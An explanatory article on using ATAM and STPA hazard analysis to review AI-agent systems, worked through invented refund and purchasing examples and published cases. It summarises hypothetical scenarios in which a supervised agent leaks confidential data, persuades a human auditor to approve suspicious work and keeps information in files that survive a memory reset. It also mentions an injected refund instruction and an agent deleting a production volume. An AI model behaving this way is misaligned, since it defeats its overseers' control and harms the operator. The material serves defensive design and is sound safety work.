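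The analysis is usually rough. Kazman, Barbacci and colleagues, in *Experience with Performing Architecture Tradeoff Analysis*, describe the aim as learning which decisions affect a quality, so that engineers can study them more closely later. Emanuilov and Dimov (2025), in *A quantitative framework for evaluating architectural patterns in ML systems*, call ATAM's metrics limited and mostly qualitative, and propose quantitative ones for machine learning systems. Their metrics cover speed and scalability, so they wouldn't help with recovery. But a team can still do arithmetic in an ATAM review, and a few multiplications can answer many of its questions.

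### Two scenarios for a refund agent

This example and all its figures are invented. An online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the returned parcel in the shop's database, and decides whether to pay. If it approves a refund, a tool sends the money immediately through a payment company. The agent pays 120 refunds an hour, day and night, at an average of €50. At the end of each six-hour shift, staff compare the refunds with the parcels that have arrived.

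The shop's first task is to decide which qualities belong in the utility tree. Ozkaya lists six that matter for systems with a learned component: monitorability, security, privacy, data centricity (treating data as a main concern of the design), explainability and sustainability (coping with parts that change at different speeds). Recovery isn't among them, so a team that copied the list would have to add it. The shop's tree might look like this:

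```
utility
  recoverability
    wrong payments     a data fault causes wrong refunds, but
                       at most EUR 1,500 leaves            high
    bad settings       staff restore the last good prompt
                       within 10 minutes                   medium
  explainability
    disputed refusals  support staff can account for any
                       refusal within 30 minutes           high
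  performance
    speed of payment   a correct refund leaves within
                       one hour                            medium
```

It would be pointless for the shop to write only that the agent should be "recoverable", because nobody could test that. Bass, Clements and Kazman, in *Understanding Quality Attributes*, make the same objection to such words and give each scenario six parts. Here are the two that the shop ranked high:

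| Part | Recovery | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Source: who or what causes the event | The warehouse's scanning software | A customer whose refund the agent refused |
| Stimulus: what happens | It marks parcels as returned when they haven't arrived, so 10% of refunds are wrong | The customer asks why, 60 days later |
| Environment: the conditions at the time | An ordinary shift, with nobody checking individual refunds | The supplier has retired the model, and the shop has changed the prompt twice |
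| Artifact: the part of the system affected | The agent, the refund tool and the shop's payment account | The decision records and the support desk's screen |
| Response: what should happen | Staff stop payments, cancel the wrong refunds that haven't left, and list those that have | A support worker finds out what the agent read, which rule applied and who approved the rule |
| Response measure: how to tell whether it worked | At most €1,500 in wrong refunds leaves the account | It takes under 30 minutes for each of 20 refusals picked at random |

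The response measure is the most useful part of the scenario because it gives the review a test that the design can fail. Setting it also requires someone, here the finance manager, to say how large a loss the shop would accept.

The design fails the explanation scenario. Its log stores the order number, the result and the agent's stated reason, but not the parcel status the agent received or the versions of the model and the prompt. If the agent wrote that a parcel hadn't arrived, the support worker couldn't tell whether the database had been wrong that day or the agent had misread it. Stakeholders may well raise this problem even if the architect doesn't. For example, Bass and colleagues say a quality assurance person might propose a scenario about reproducing the system's state just before a fault.

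After the team adds the missing fields, it also matters how many of the 20 refusals have to pass. If one record in ten is still incomplete, all 20 records in a random sample would be complete about 12% of the time. If the shop required only 19 complete records, the faulty system would pass about 39% of the time. A program that checks every record for empty fields would be a stronger test, and the support worker could then spend the time checking whether the records make sense.

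### How much money could leave the account

The recovery scenario needs a calculation. If the scanning fault begins at the start of a shift, staff find it six hours later:

```
120 refunds an hour x 6 hours = 720 refunds
720 x 10% wrong               = 72 wrong refunds
72 x EUR 50                   = EUR 3,600
```

This figure is the shop's exposure, the amount it could lose before anyone steps in. It is more than twice the €1,500 limit.

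Suppose the architect proposes holding every payment for four hours to create an undo window. When staff find the fault after six hours, only the refunds from the first two hours have been paid out, and the wrong ones total 120 × 2 × 10% × €50 = €1,200. The other €2,400 is still in the queue, where staff can cancel it.

| Staff find the fault after | Wrong refunds that left, no hold | Wrong refunds that left, four-hour hold |
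|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | €1,200 | €0 |
| 4 hours | €2,400 | €0 |
| 6 hours | €3,600 | €1,200 |
| 12 hours | €7,200 | €4,800 |

The hold saves at most €2,400, however long staff take to find the fault. Once the first payments have left the queue, each further hour costs €600 with or without the hold, so detection time is a sensitivity point.

Based on the first row, staff could instead check the parcels every two hours, which would limit the loss to €1,200 without any hold. This would take more of their time, but no customer would have to wait. Staff couldn't rely on complaints to find the fault sooner, because a customer who has received €50 by mistake has little reason to mention it.

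Responding also takes time. At the six-hour point the queue holds 480 refunds, of which 48 are wrong. If staff spend half an hour working out which ones to cancel while payments continue, the shop pays out another €300, which brings the total to the €1,500 limit. The shop therefore needs a single control that freezes the whole queue, so that staff can sort the refunds once payments have stopped.

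The trade-off is that all 2,880 customers a day would wait four hours, even on days when nothing is wrong, and the design would no longer meet the shop's target of paying a correct refund within an hour. Many customers might hardly notice, since a card refund can take days to reach them anyway, but they would notice if the shop refunded them with vouchers they wanted to spend straight away. ATAM leaves this choice to the business owners, who can now see both sides of it before anyone builds the queue.

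### The finding as a reviewer would record it

```
finding       R1, risk
scenario      a data fault causes wrong refunds (ranked high)
decision      the refund tool pays at once, and staff compare
              refunds with parcels every six hours
consequence   EUR 3,600 leaves before staff find the fault;
              the limit is EUR 1,500
sensitivity   time to find the fault: EUR 600 an hour
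option A      hold payments for four hours: EUR 1,200 leaves
option B      compare parcels every two hours: EUR 1,200 leaves
trade-off     A: every customer waits four hours
              B: staff make three times as many checks
assumptions   10% wrong, EUR 50 each, payments stop at once
goal at risk  keep losses from refund errors within budget
decided by    finance manager, before release
```

The assumptions need their own line in the record because the answer depends on them. If 20% of the refunds were wrong, both options would let €2,400 go out, and neither would be good enough. With the assumptions written down, someone reading the record a year later, when the shop is twice as busy, can redo the calculation in a minute.

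The team would record non-risks in the same way. One might be that a repeated request can't pay a customer twice, because the refund tool uses idempotency keys.

### What ATAM reviews have found

The best evidence on what such reviews turn up comes from the SEI itself. Bass, Nord and colleagues (2006), in *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations*, analysed the final reports of 18 ATAM evaluations from 2000 to 2005. Twelve of the systems were for the US Department of Defense, two for another government agency and four for companies. The reports contained 99 risk themes, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories. Four of these came up in more than half of the evaluations:

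- *Performance.* For example, nobody had modelled how fast the system would be.
- *Requirements.* They were unclear, disputed or still changing.
- *Unrecognised needs.* The developers had overlooked something important, or skipped it because they were short of time.
- *Organisational awareness.* The organisation hadn't planned for the training, tools or coordination that the design would need.

The researchers also separated risks that came from a questionable decision from risks that came from something nobody had done. The aircraft maker Boeing applied the same rules to its own evaluations:

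| Origin of the risk theme | SEI | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 57 | 16 |
| Questionable decision | 25 | 11 |
| Neither, or unclear | 17 | 1 |

Omissions outnumber questionable decisions in both sets. Two people sorted the SEI's themes separately and mostly agreed, so the difference probably isn't due to one person's judgment. All the security themes were omissions.

A reviewer can miss an omission in a design document because there is no text to criticise. The refund agent's log omits the parcel's status, for example, but nobody decided to leave it out. The immediate payments might be a similar case, if the payment company's tool simply works that way and nobody considered a delay. It is therefore worth asking the architect who decided each of these things, and when.

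The SEI reviewed only systems whose owners had asked for a review and could justify the cost, so the study's sample isn't typical. The evaluation teams often included performance experts who tended to look for problems in their own specialty, which may be one reason performance came up so often. The researchers found no link between a system's field or stated goals and its risk themes, but with 18 evaluations they could have missed a moderate one. They counted only the risks that reviewers reported, and they did not follow the systems to see which risks led to actual failures.

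### Whether a review is worth its cost

A full ATAM takes the evaluation team 20 to 30 person-days, according to Bass and colleagues, and also takes up the architect's and stakeholders' time. The shop would be foolish to do that much work to avoid losing €3,600. A lightweight version for smaller projects takes four to six hours, including two or three for analysing the top scenarios, and can use the organisation's own staff, but it may not probe as deeply.

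The SEI's guidebook to ATAM and two related methods, excerpted by InformIT, claims that evaluations pay for themselves. The evidence is weaker than that. Nord, Bergey and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Conducting ATAM Evaluations on Army Programs*, surveyed 12 US Army programmes that had held 11 ATAM reviews and five related workshops between 2002 and 2007. These were the answers:

| What the programmes reported | Number |
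|---|---|
| A better understanding of the requirements, the design decisions and the risks | 12 of 12 |
| A better basis for controlling cost and schedule | 10 of 12 |
| An improved architecture | 8 of 12 |
| A higher-quality system | 6 of 10 |
| A lower cost than their usual techniques | 6 of 12 |
| An expected overall saving in cost or time | A minority |

The programmes were judging their own work in a survey by the institute that invented the method, and there was no comparison group. Even so, only a minority expected to save money or time overall. The most believable result is that people understood their system better afterwards, which they were in a good position to judge. Eleven of the 12 also later used the techniques to look for more risks, so they probably didn't think the exercise was a waste of time.

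### Language models as reviewers

A language model might do some of the work for teams put off by the cost. In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft's Copilot with nine groups of university students who had carried out ATAM on a system from their course. The researchers discarded two groups whose scenarios were poor. They gave Copilot the other groups' documents and asked it for risks, sensitivity points, trade-offs and a choice of scenarios.

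Copilot usually listed more items than the students. In one group the students named three sensitivity points and Copilot named eight, and in another the students named one trade-off and Copilot named six. Its choice of scenarios clearly differed from the students' in only four of 30 comparisons.

The researchers concluded that Copilot's results were mostly better and more accurate, but they had not measured accuracy. They left it to later work to assess how severe the extra risks were and whether the extra trade-offs were correct. Some of those trade-offs concerned cost or ease of use, which the students had been told to ignore. Copilot was also being compared with undergraduates, who are an easy standard to beat.

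*Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026) compared evaluations by a group of agents with 39 published evaluations by professionals. Of the published evaluations, 18 used ATAM and 21 used SAAM, an older method concerned mainly with how easily a system can be changed. The agents received each system's description without the human reviewers' findings. They played a customer, a manager, an architect and an evaluation team, and wrote their results in a shared file. The architect could reject a scenario that conflicted with the system's constraints, and the manager then had to revise it.

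Two of the researchers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Completeness meant how many of the human reviewers' critical findings the agents had also found. These are the scores for ATAM:

| Model | Relevance | Coherence | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

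The paper's abstract gives completeness as 3.9, but that score comes from SAAM. When Gemini graded the reports, it gave all three models higher completeness scores than the researchers did, so a team shouldn't rely on a model to judge whether a model's review is complete.

The agents' main fault was listing too much. They put minor problems, such as mismatched software components, ahead of structural ones, and couldn't tell which risks mattered to the business. On average an ATAM run took less than five minutes, and the most expensive model cost about $0.40 a run, while the researchers estimate $5,000 to $10,000 for a human review. But the estimate for the agents leaves out the time somebody still has to spend sorting through the list.

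The conditions were also unusually favourable. Kakran and colleagues acknowledge that the agents worked from tidy summaries, whereas real reviewers face missing documents and people who contradict one another. The ATAM runs went better when the input included draft scenarios from the original paper, so people had already done part of the work of devising scenarios. Some of the published evaluations may also have been in the models' training data.

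One result suggests that the agents can still help by raising scenarios that people miss. Claude raised a scenario about the time and cost of realistic missile simulations in Wargame 2000, a US military system. The human review, described in *Using the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method to Evaluate a Wargame Simulation System* (2001), did not include it. The researchers recommend using the agents to write a first draft, with a human architect deleting what doesn't matter and writing the recommendations. This would suit the shop's lightweight review, because its typical agenda sets aside no time for thinking up new scenarios.

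### What if the agent does something nobody imagined?

ATAM tests a design only against scenarios that somebody has proposed, which is a serious weakness when the system contains an agent. The shop's staff will think of wrong refunds and angry customers because they have seen both. They may not think of an agent that refunds last month's orders because a customer's message contained an instruction to do so. Inviting more stakeholders helps, but they will mostly draw on the same experience with refund clerks.

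The voting in step 7 adds to the problem. A scenario that seems far-fetched will get few votes even if it would ruin the company, and the team may never analyze it.

A good way to find scenarios is to start from what the agent is permitted to do instead of what it is meant to do. The architect lists every credential the agent can reach and every operation each one allows, then uses the worst operation as the stimulus of a scenario, without having to explain why the agent would perform it. For PocketOS, this would have led the architect from a token for managing web addresses to the deletion of a production volume.

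The shop's list might begin like this:

| Permission | Intended use | Worst use it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a past payment | Repay customers who returned goods | Refund every recent order |
| Change order records | Mark an order as refunded | Mark parcels as returned, so that wrong refunds look correct |
| Send email | Tell a customer the result | Promise refunds to every customer |

The second row shows why staff should keep comparing refunds with actual parcels. A program that checked refunds against a database the agent can change might miss a bad refund.

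The first row changes the calculation. Suppose the payment company accepts ten refund requests a second, or 36,000 an hour. If the agent worked at that speed and every refund was wrong, the same formula would give these results after six hours:

| Case | Wrong refunds an hour | Loss with no hold | Loss with a four-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning fault | 12 | €3,600 | €1,200 |
| Worst permitted use | 36,000 | €10.8 million | €3.6 million |
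| Worst permitted use, with a cap of 200 refunds an hour | 200 | €60,000 | €20,000 |

The account might run out of money first, and somebody would probably notice sooner. But the four-hour hold, which was enough for the scanning fault, is not enough here. The shop also needs an hourly cap on refunds and an alarm when the agent reaches it. The agent issues 120 refunds in a normal hour, so a cap of 200 would rarely block legitimate ones. If the alarm sounded within the first hour and staff froze the queue, the hold would prevent any money from leaving. An exposure of millions would also justify a more thorough review than €3,600 did.

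Starting from permissions also leaves gaps. The list omits any credential the search missed, and it does little to reveal harm from ordinary, permitted actions. In the scanning fault, each refund was the kind the agent was supposed to make, and the scenario came from somebody who knew what goes wrong in warehouses. STPA, a hazard analysis, examines more systematically when a permitted command becomes unsafe.

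A checklist can cover some of what remains. Bass and colleagues describe questionnaires based on tactics, standard design techniques for achieving a particular quality. For each technique, the analyst records whether the system uses it, the risks of using it or leaving it out, where it is in the code, and what the team assumed. If rollback is on the list, the analyst has to ask about it even when nobody can imagine needing it. The method is therefore good at finding omissions, but only of techniques already on the list.

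The shop can combine these in one afternoon if the architect brings the list of permissions to the meeting. The team should analyse the worst permitted action regardless of the vote, and spend the rest of the time on the highest-ranked scenarios. Before release, a reviewer can use the agent's credentials to send 201 refunds in an hour directly to the payment company's test service, bypassing the shop's refund tool. If the 201st goes through, the agent could get around the shop's cap.

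## A hazard analysis (STPA) of an automatic controller

An ATAM review covers only the scenarios that somebody proposes. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts derive scenarios from the system by listing its commands and working out when each one would be unsafe. The method grew out of work by Nancy Leveson at MIT in the early 2000s, and engineers now use it for aircraft, cars and railways.

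Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen even when no part of a system has failed. In one of their examples, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries in Washington State, the motion of the ships set off the devices. Although the cars, devices and ships had all worked properly, nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

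### The four steps

1. *Losses and hazards.* The analysts list the outcomes that the system's owners can't accept, such as losing customers' data. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A database with no copy elsewhere is in a hazardous state even on days when it works perfectly.
2. *Control structure.* They draw the controllers, the processes under their control, the commands that go down and the feedback that comes back up. A controller can be a program, an AI agent, a person or a whole team.
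3. *Unsafe control actions.* For each command, they look for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. The controller might not give the command when the system needs it, or might give the wrong one. It might give the command too early, too late or out of order. Or the command might stop too soon or last too long.
4. *Loss scenarios.* They work out how each unsafe control action could come about. The controller may decide badly, or its feedback may be wrong or missing. The command may also never arrive, or the process may not respond to it properly.

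Unlike a sudden failure, a hazardous state can last for weeks before anything goes wrong, which gives people time to notice and correct it.

The control structure drawn in step 2 leaves out most of the software's detail. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical control structure for one of Google's systems has 10 to 15 boxes, although the system may have millions of lines of code.

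### Google's quota rightsizer

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), published in a USENIX magazine, describes one case, a program called the quota rightsizer. Google sets quotas for the computing resources that some internal services may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the rightsizer lowers the quota. This is ordinary automation, and the article doesn't describe any learned model in the rightsizer, but the same STPA questions would apply to an AI agent that could lower quotas.

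```
                    lower the quota
quota rightsizer  ------------------->  quota system
                  <-------------------
                     current usage
```

The command is unsafe if it takes a quota below what the service needs. The analysts set a safety requirement that the rightsizer must never do this, then looked for ways it could. The weak point was the feedback, because the usage figure came from several data collectors and some complicated calculations. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would cut the quota even though it was working as designed.

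An invented example shows why testing the rightsizer alone wouldn't reveal this. A service uses 400 units of capacity in each of two data centres and has a quota of 1,000. The rightsizer sets quotas 25% above usage, so it should leave this one at 800 × 1.25 = 1,000. But if the figures from one data centre go missing, the rightsizer calculates from a usage of 400 and sets the quota at 500. Its arithmetic is correct, but the service is now 300 units short.

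In 2021 the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning that it was pending. After the delay, the new quota took effect and caused a significant outage.

Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage, gives the delay as 30 days, and adds that no engineer was monitoring the signs of the coming change. That delay is fifteen times as long as the 48 hours Railway now allows for recovering a deleted volume, but it did not prevent the outage.

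Neither account says whether the analysis came before or after the outage, but Holthaus mentions the outage alongside others that Google has analysed with STPA, which suggests the analysis came afterwards. If so, the case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because analysts who know how a system failed also know which command to examine. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google has since anticipated similar problems in many other systems and that its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage, but they don't list the scenarios.

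The main finding was that engineers had worked hard on the rightsizer's decisions but understood its feedback less well. The remedies involved redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer. The article doesn't specify them, but the system could, for example, tell a service's owners about every pending cut. It could also limit each cut to 20%. The invented service would then first drop from 1,000 units to 800, which is just enough. A second cut would still cause an outage, so the limit would help only if the owners had heard about the first.

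### What a component-by-component analysis can miss

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method in which engineers take each component in turn, list the ways it could fail, and work out what each failure would do to the system. For the rightsizer, part of the result might be:

| Component | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Sends no figures | Usage looks too low and the quota falls too far |
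| Rightsizer | Stops running | Quotas stay as they are |
| Quota system | Rejects a change | The old quota stays in force |

A careful engineer could therefore find the bad usage figure with FMEA. The missing warning is harder to find because the system had no component to send it, so the FMEA table has no row for it.

Leveson and Thomas explain that FMEA assumes that analysts can study a system's parts separately and then combine the results. They accept that this worked well for older electromechanical equipment but argue that it works less well for software, where the parts affect one another in less obvious ways.

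A second Google case shows the difference, and here the analysis clearly came first, since nobody had yet built the system. Its purpose was to add road closures to Google Maps. A program would receive a file of current closures, compare it with the previous file, and send any differences to the map. Klein and colleagues give this sequence:

1. The first file lists closures on the I-95 motorway and 14th Street, and both are on the map.
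2. The second file adds 25th Street. The program sends the new closure to the map, but the request fails.
3. The third file also lists 25th Street. The program compares it with the second file, finds no difference for that street, and sends nothing.

Drivers would still see 25th Street as open, because the program treated the previous file as a record of what was on the map. The revised design gave the program feedback from the map.

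Klein and colleagues say that no component failed in this case, which slightly overstates STPA's advantage. The request in step 2 had to fail first, and an engineer using FMEA could have listed that failure, but might also have assumed that the next file would correct it. The mistake becomes visible when somebody asks what information the program has about the map.

STPA and FMEA have been hard to compare fairly. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They helped develop STPA and teach it, and they give no figures for the claim, but refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and concluded that the results were similar. A team that already uses FMEA well may therefore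 gain less from STPA than Leveson and Thomas suggest, particularly if it already looks closely at feedback.

### An AI agent under supervision

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a proposed AI system. In it, an AI company lets a language-model agent run research experiments that involve confidential code, without knowing how far it can trust the agent. Other models, automatic checks and a human auditor supervise the agent.

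The published analysis is a demonstration and covers a small part of the system. Mylius listed six possible losses and followed one, the loss of confidential research. Of 18 hazards, Mylius followed the one in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, then chose four unsafe control actions and worked out a scenario for each:

- The team in charge of the safeguards detects a leak but delays shutting the agent down, because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist.
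- The surrounding software resets the agent's memory, but a bug stops the reset from working and nothing checks whether it did.
- The agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions.
- The agent keeps information in files that the reset doesn't clear.

The failed reset is an example of unrecoverable state that looks recoverable. The operator gives the right command and believes the agent is back in its earlier condition, but the agent still has everything it learned. Reviewers could easily leave the delayed shutdown out of a technical review because it comes from a conflict between managers.

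Mylius compared the results with an earlier safety case for the same system, meaning a structured argument that it is safe enough to use. The analysis identified factors that would have made the safety case stronger if it had addressed them. But the safety case was only a sketch and, as Mylius notes, "was not intended to be exhaustive", so its gaps don't show how much a serious but less structured review would miss. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same factors. A better test would give two teams the same design and the same number of hours, with only one team using STPA. Nobody has yet tested the proposed safeguards against the four scenarios, and Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with help from its developers.

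### The command "delete volume"

The first of the two faults that an architecture review should find is a command with no way back. PocketOS lost its database to such a command. Suppose a company's engineers and its coding agent can both tell a cloud provider to delete a volume, and the provider waits 48 hours before it does so. The command could be unsafe in each of the four ways:

| Problem | Example | What the design needs |
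|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | A volume of former customers' data stays online after the date for erasing it | A deletion date for each volume, and an alert when it passes |
| The command is wrong | The agent deletes a volume that the live service uses | A block on deleting any volume in use |
| The timing or order is wrong | An engineer deletes the old volume before the copy to a new one has finished | A check that the copy is complete and readable |
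| The command lasts too long | Staff find the mistake, but the deletion stays pending and goes ahead | A cancel button that the engineer on duty can use |

Someone who thought only about accidental deletion might ban the command altogether, and the company would then break its promise to erase old data.

An analyst could complete this table without considering whether a deletion can be reversed, because none of the four categories concerns reversibility. The analyst can fill this gap by treating "restore volume" as a separate command. If the analyst can't draw an arrow for it from any controller in the control structure, the design provides no way to reverse a deletion. Otherwise, the analyst can repeat the steps for this command to find out when restoring would fail.

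Klein and colleagues do this for "roll back", the command that returns a faulty online service to its previous version. Their scenarios suggest similar ones for a volume:

| What goes wrong | Rolling back a service | Restoring a volume |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Two teams share on-call duty and each expects the other to act | Staff think the volume held only test data |
| The feedback | The alerts go to the wrong group | The email about the deletion goes to somebody on holiday |
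| The command's route | The engineer lacks permission, which the system reports only when the rollback starts | The engineer on duty has no login for the cloud provider |
| The process | The old version needs another service, which engineers have since switched off | The volume comes back, but nobody kept the key that decrypts it |

A rollback can stop working even if nobody changes it directly. Here, it would have worked until engineers switched off the service, which the old version relied on but the new version no longer needed. A company that has tested its rollback should therefore test it again after removing anything the old version relies on.

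### A person who can't see why

STPA treats the second fault, an unexplainable decision, as a feedback problem. For example, a control structure would show a Dutch official who checked benefit applications as a controller, with an incoming arrow labelled "risk score" and an outgoing arrow labelled "accept or refuse". An analyst would ask what the official needs to know to refuse the right people, and would find that the incoming arrow didn't include the model's reasons.

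Holthaus gives a similar example from Google. Analysts drew a system as four boxes and immediately noticed that one controller received no feedback from the one below it, so it lacked the information it needed to make decisions. Holthaus has often found such gaps, because developers usually design the command path carefully and spend less time on the feedback path.

Who writes the feedback also matters. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the agent can influence the auditor through the feedback the auditor receives. A purchasing manager who reads only the assistant's summary of an order is in a similar position, so the manager should get the stock figure and the supplier's email directly from the systems that hold them.

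STPA is less suited to checking whether a decision can be explained months later. A controller uses feedback to choose what to do next, but an investigator needs a saved record. The official's screen could show every reason on the day without saving any of them. To cover this, the analysts can list "we can't account for a decision" as a loss in step 1 and add the investigator to the drawing in step 2, with a command such as "correct a past decision". They will then ask what feedback the investigator gets and how long it lasts. The replay experiments showed that even a complete record may not reveal the cause, so the analysts should also ask whether the investigator can re-run the decision.

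### What STPA costs and how much depends on the analyst

Published figures for the cost vary with how much of the system the analysts covered. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein gives the figures for the road closures, and Mylius reports those for an earlier pilot at Google. The slides *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describe an analysis of a system made up mostly of people, a programme for choosing training material about generative AI.

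| Subject | Expert time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a Google service | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents |
| Road closures on Google Maps | About 27 hours, shared by five engineers | Seven design flaws |
| Training programme | About 50 hours, shared by three people | Accurate findings, but not exhaustive |

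The 27 hours included correcting the design document. The engineers found three of the flaws in the first hour and a half, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the problems after launch would have taken months. An architecture review that finds a flaw in a document in a few meetings is plainly worth doing. But these figures come from Google staff who promote the method, and they don't say how many of the seven flaws the same five engineers would have found in 27 hours of ordinary design review.

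Google's engineers rarely finish an analysis. They usually stop after about 20%, because by then they have found so much to fix. This is a sensible use of time, but it gives up the method's main advantage over brainstorming, which is that it covers the whole system, and the worst flaw may be in the 80% they skip. Google also departs from MIT's approach by choosing which problems to fix first, partly by how cheaply it can prevent them. The method's stricter users, such as analysts working on nuclear plants, would have to deal with every problem.

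The results also depend on who does the analysis. Mylius acknowledges that critics may find the method subjective. Holthaus reports that a two-day workshop wasn't long enough to teach people to draw a useful control structure, and that choosing the right level of detail was especially difficult. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Only about half of those who registered came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. Holthaus recommends working with an expert until a team has experience of its own.

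A company can roughly estimate how many scenarios its analysts have missed by having two of them work separately. Suppose one finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's scenarios. If the second analyst also found about half of all scenarios, the total is about 30. Together the two found 25, so about five remain. The real number is probably higher, because both analysts are likely to miss scenarios that are hard to think of. If the two lists barely overlap, the results depend mostly on which analyst the company asked.

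Language models might reduce the effort STPA takes. Mylius argues that they can help more with STPA than with an open-ended review, because the method divides the work into small, clearly defined tasks. Somebody who knows the system would still need to check their answers, since a model can fill in every cell of a table but leave a controller out of the control structure diagram.

### The Five Eyes guidance and rules for approval

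In May 2026, government cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommended STPA in joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance also recommends a version of STPA for security and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents. The agencies reason that checking each component isn't enough, because the risks of agents often come from interactions between components.

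The guidance is advice from experienced bodies. It reports no trial in which STPA made an agent safer, so a company shouldn't cite it as evidence that the method works.

Its recommendations on approval are more immediately useful. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match. They also advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. They give no formula, but simple arithmetic for the wholesaler's purchasing assistant shows why all three factors matter.

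Suppose the assistant gets one action in 1,000 wrong. It places 20,000 small orders a year, so about 20 are mistakes, and cancelling them at £15 each costs £300. Having a clerk spend a minute approving every order would take 333 hours a year, which would cost far more. The assistant also deletes about ten old databases a year. At the same error rate, it would delete the wrong one about once a century, but that mistake could close the business. Spending five minutes approving each deletion would take less than an hour a year. The wholesaler should let the orders through and require approval for deletions, even though a wrong order is much more likely.

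The rules might look like this:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order up to £500 of stock | A small surplus | Yes, until the supplier ships it | The assistant acts, and staff receive a daily list |
| Pay £20,000 to a new supplier | The money may go to a fraudster | Rarely | A manager approves each payment |
| Email the price list to an outsider | Competitors learn the prices | No | A manager approves each email |
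| Delete a log | Nobody can explain earlier decisions | No | The system holds the request until a person has reviewed it |

The rule for logs comes directly from the guidance, which treats requests to delete logs or audit records as a special case. Deleting them has both faults, because it can't be reversed and it makes other decisions unexplainable.

According to the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Instructing the agent to ask before it does anything destructive doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent would still have to judge what counts as destructive, and PocketOS's agent judged wrongly. Ordinary code should compare each command with the list of actions that need approval and hold any that match.

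Under the guidance, organisations should also use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This sensible precaution protects a company only if the agent's permissions are as limited as its task. PocketOS had given its agent a routine job in staging.

Approval has costs of its own, since people who receive too many requests stop reading them. It is also a command like any other, so the approver needs feedback. A message that says only "Delete volume 8f3? Yes/No" puts the engineer in the same position as the Dutch officials with their risk scores. A better request would contain the facts that decide the matter:

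```
request        delete volume 8f3
from           coding agent, working on the staging login
used by        staging and PRODUCTION
last written   40 seconds ago
other copies   none newer than three months
undo window    48 hours
```

Code should collect these facts from the cloud provider, because the agent's description might repeat the mistake that led to the request. An engineer who reads "PRODUCTION" and "40 seconds ago" can refuse the request without knowing the agent's reasoning.
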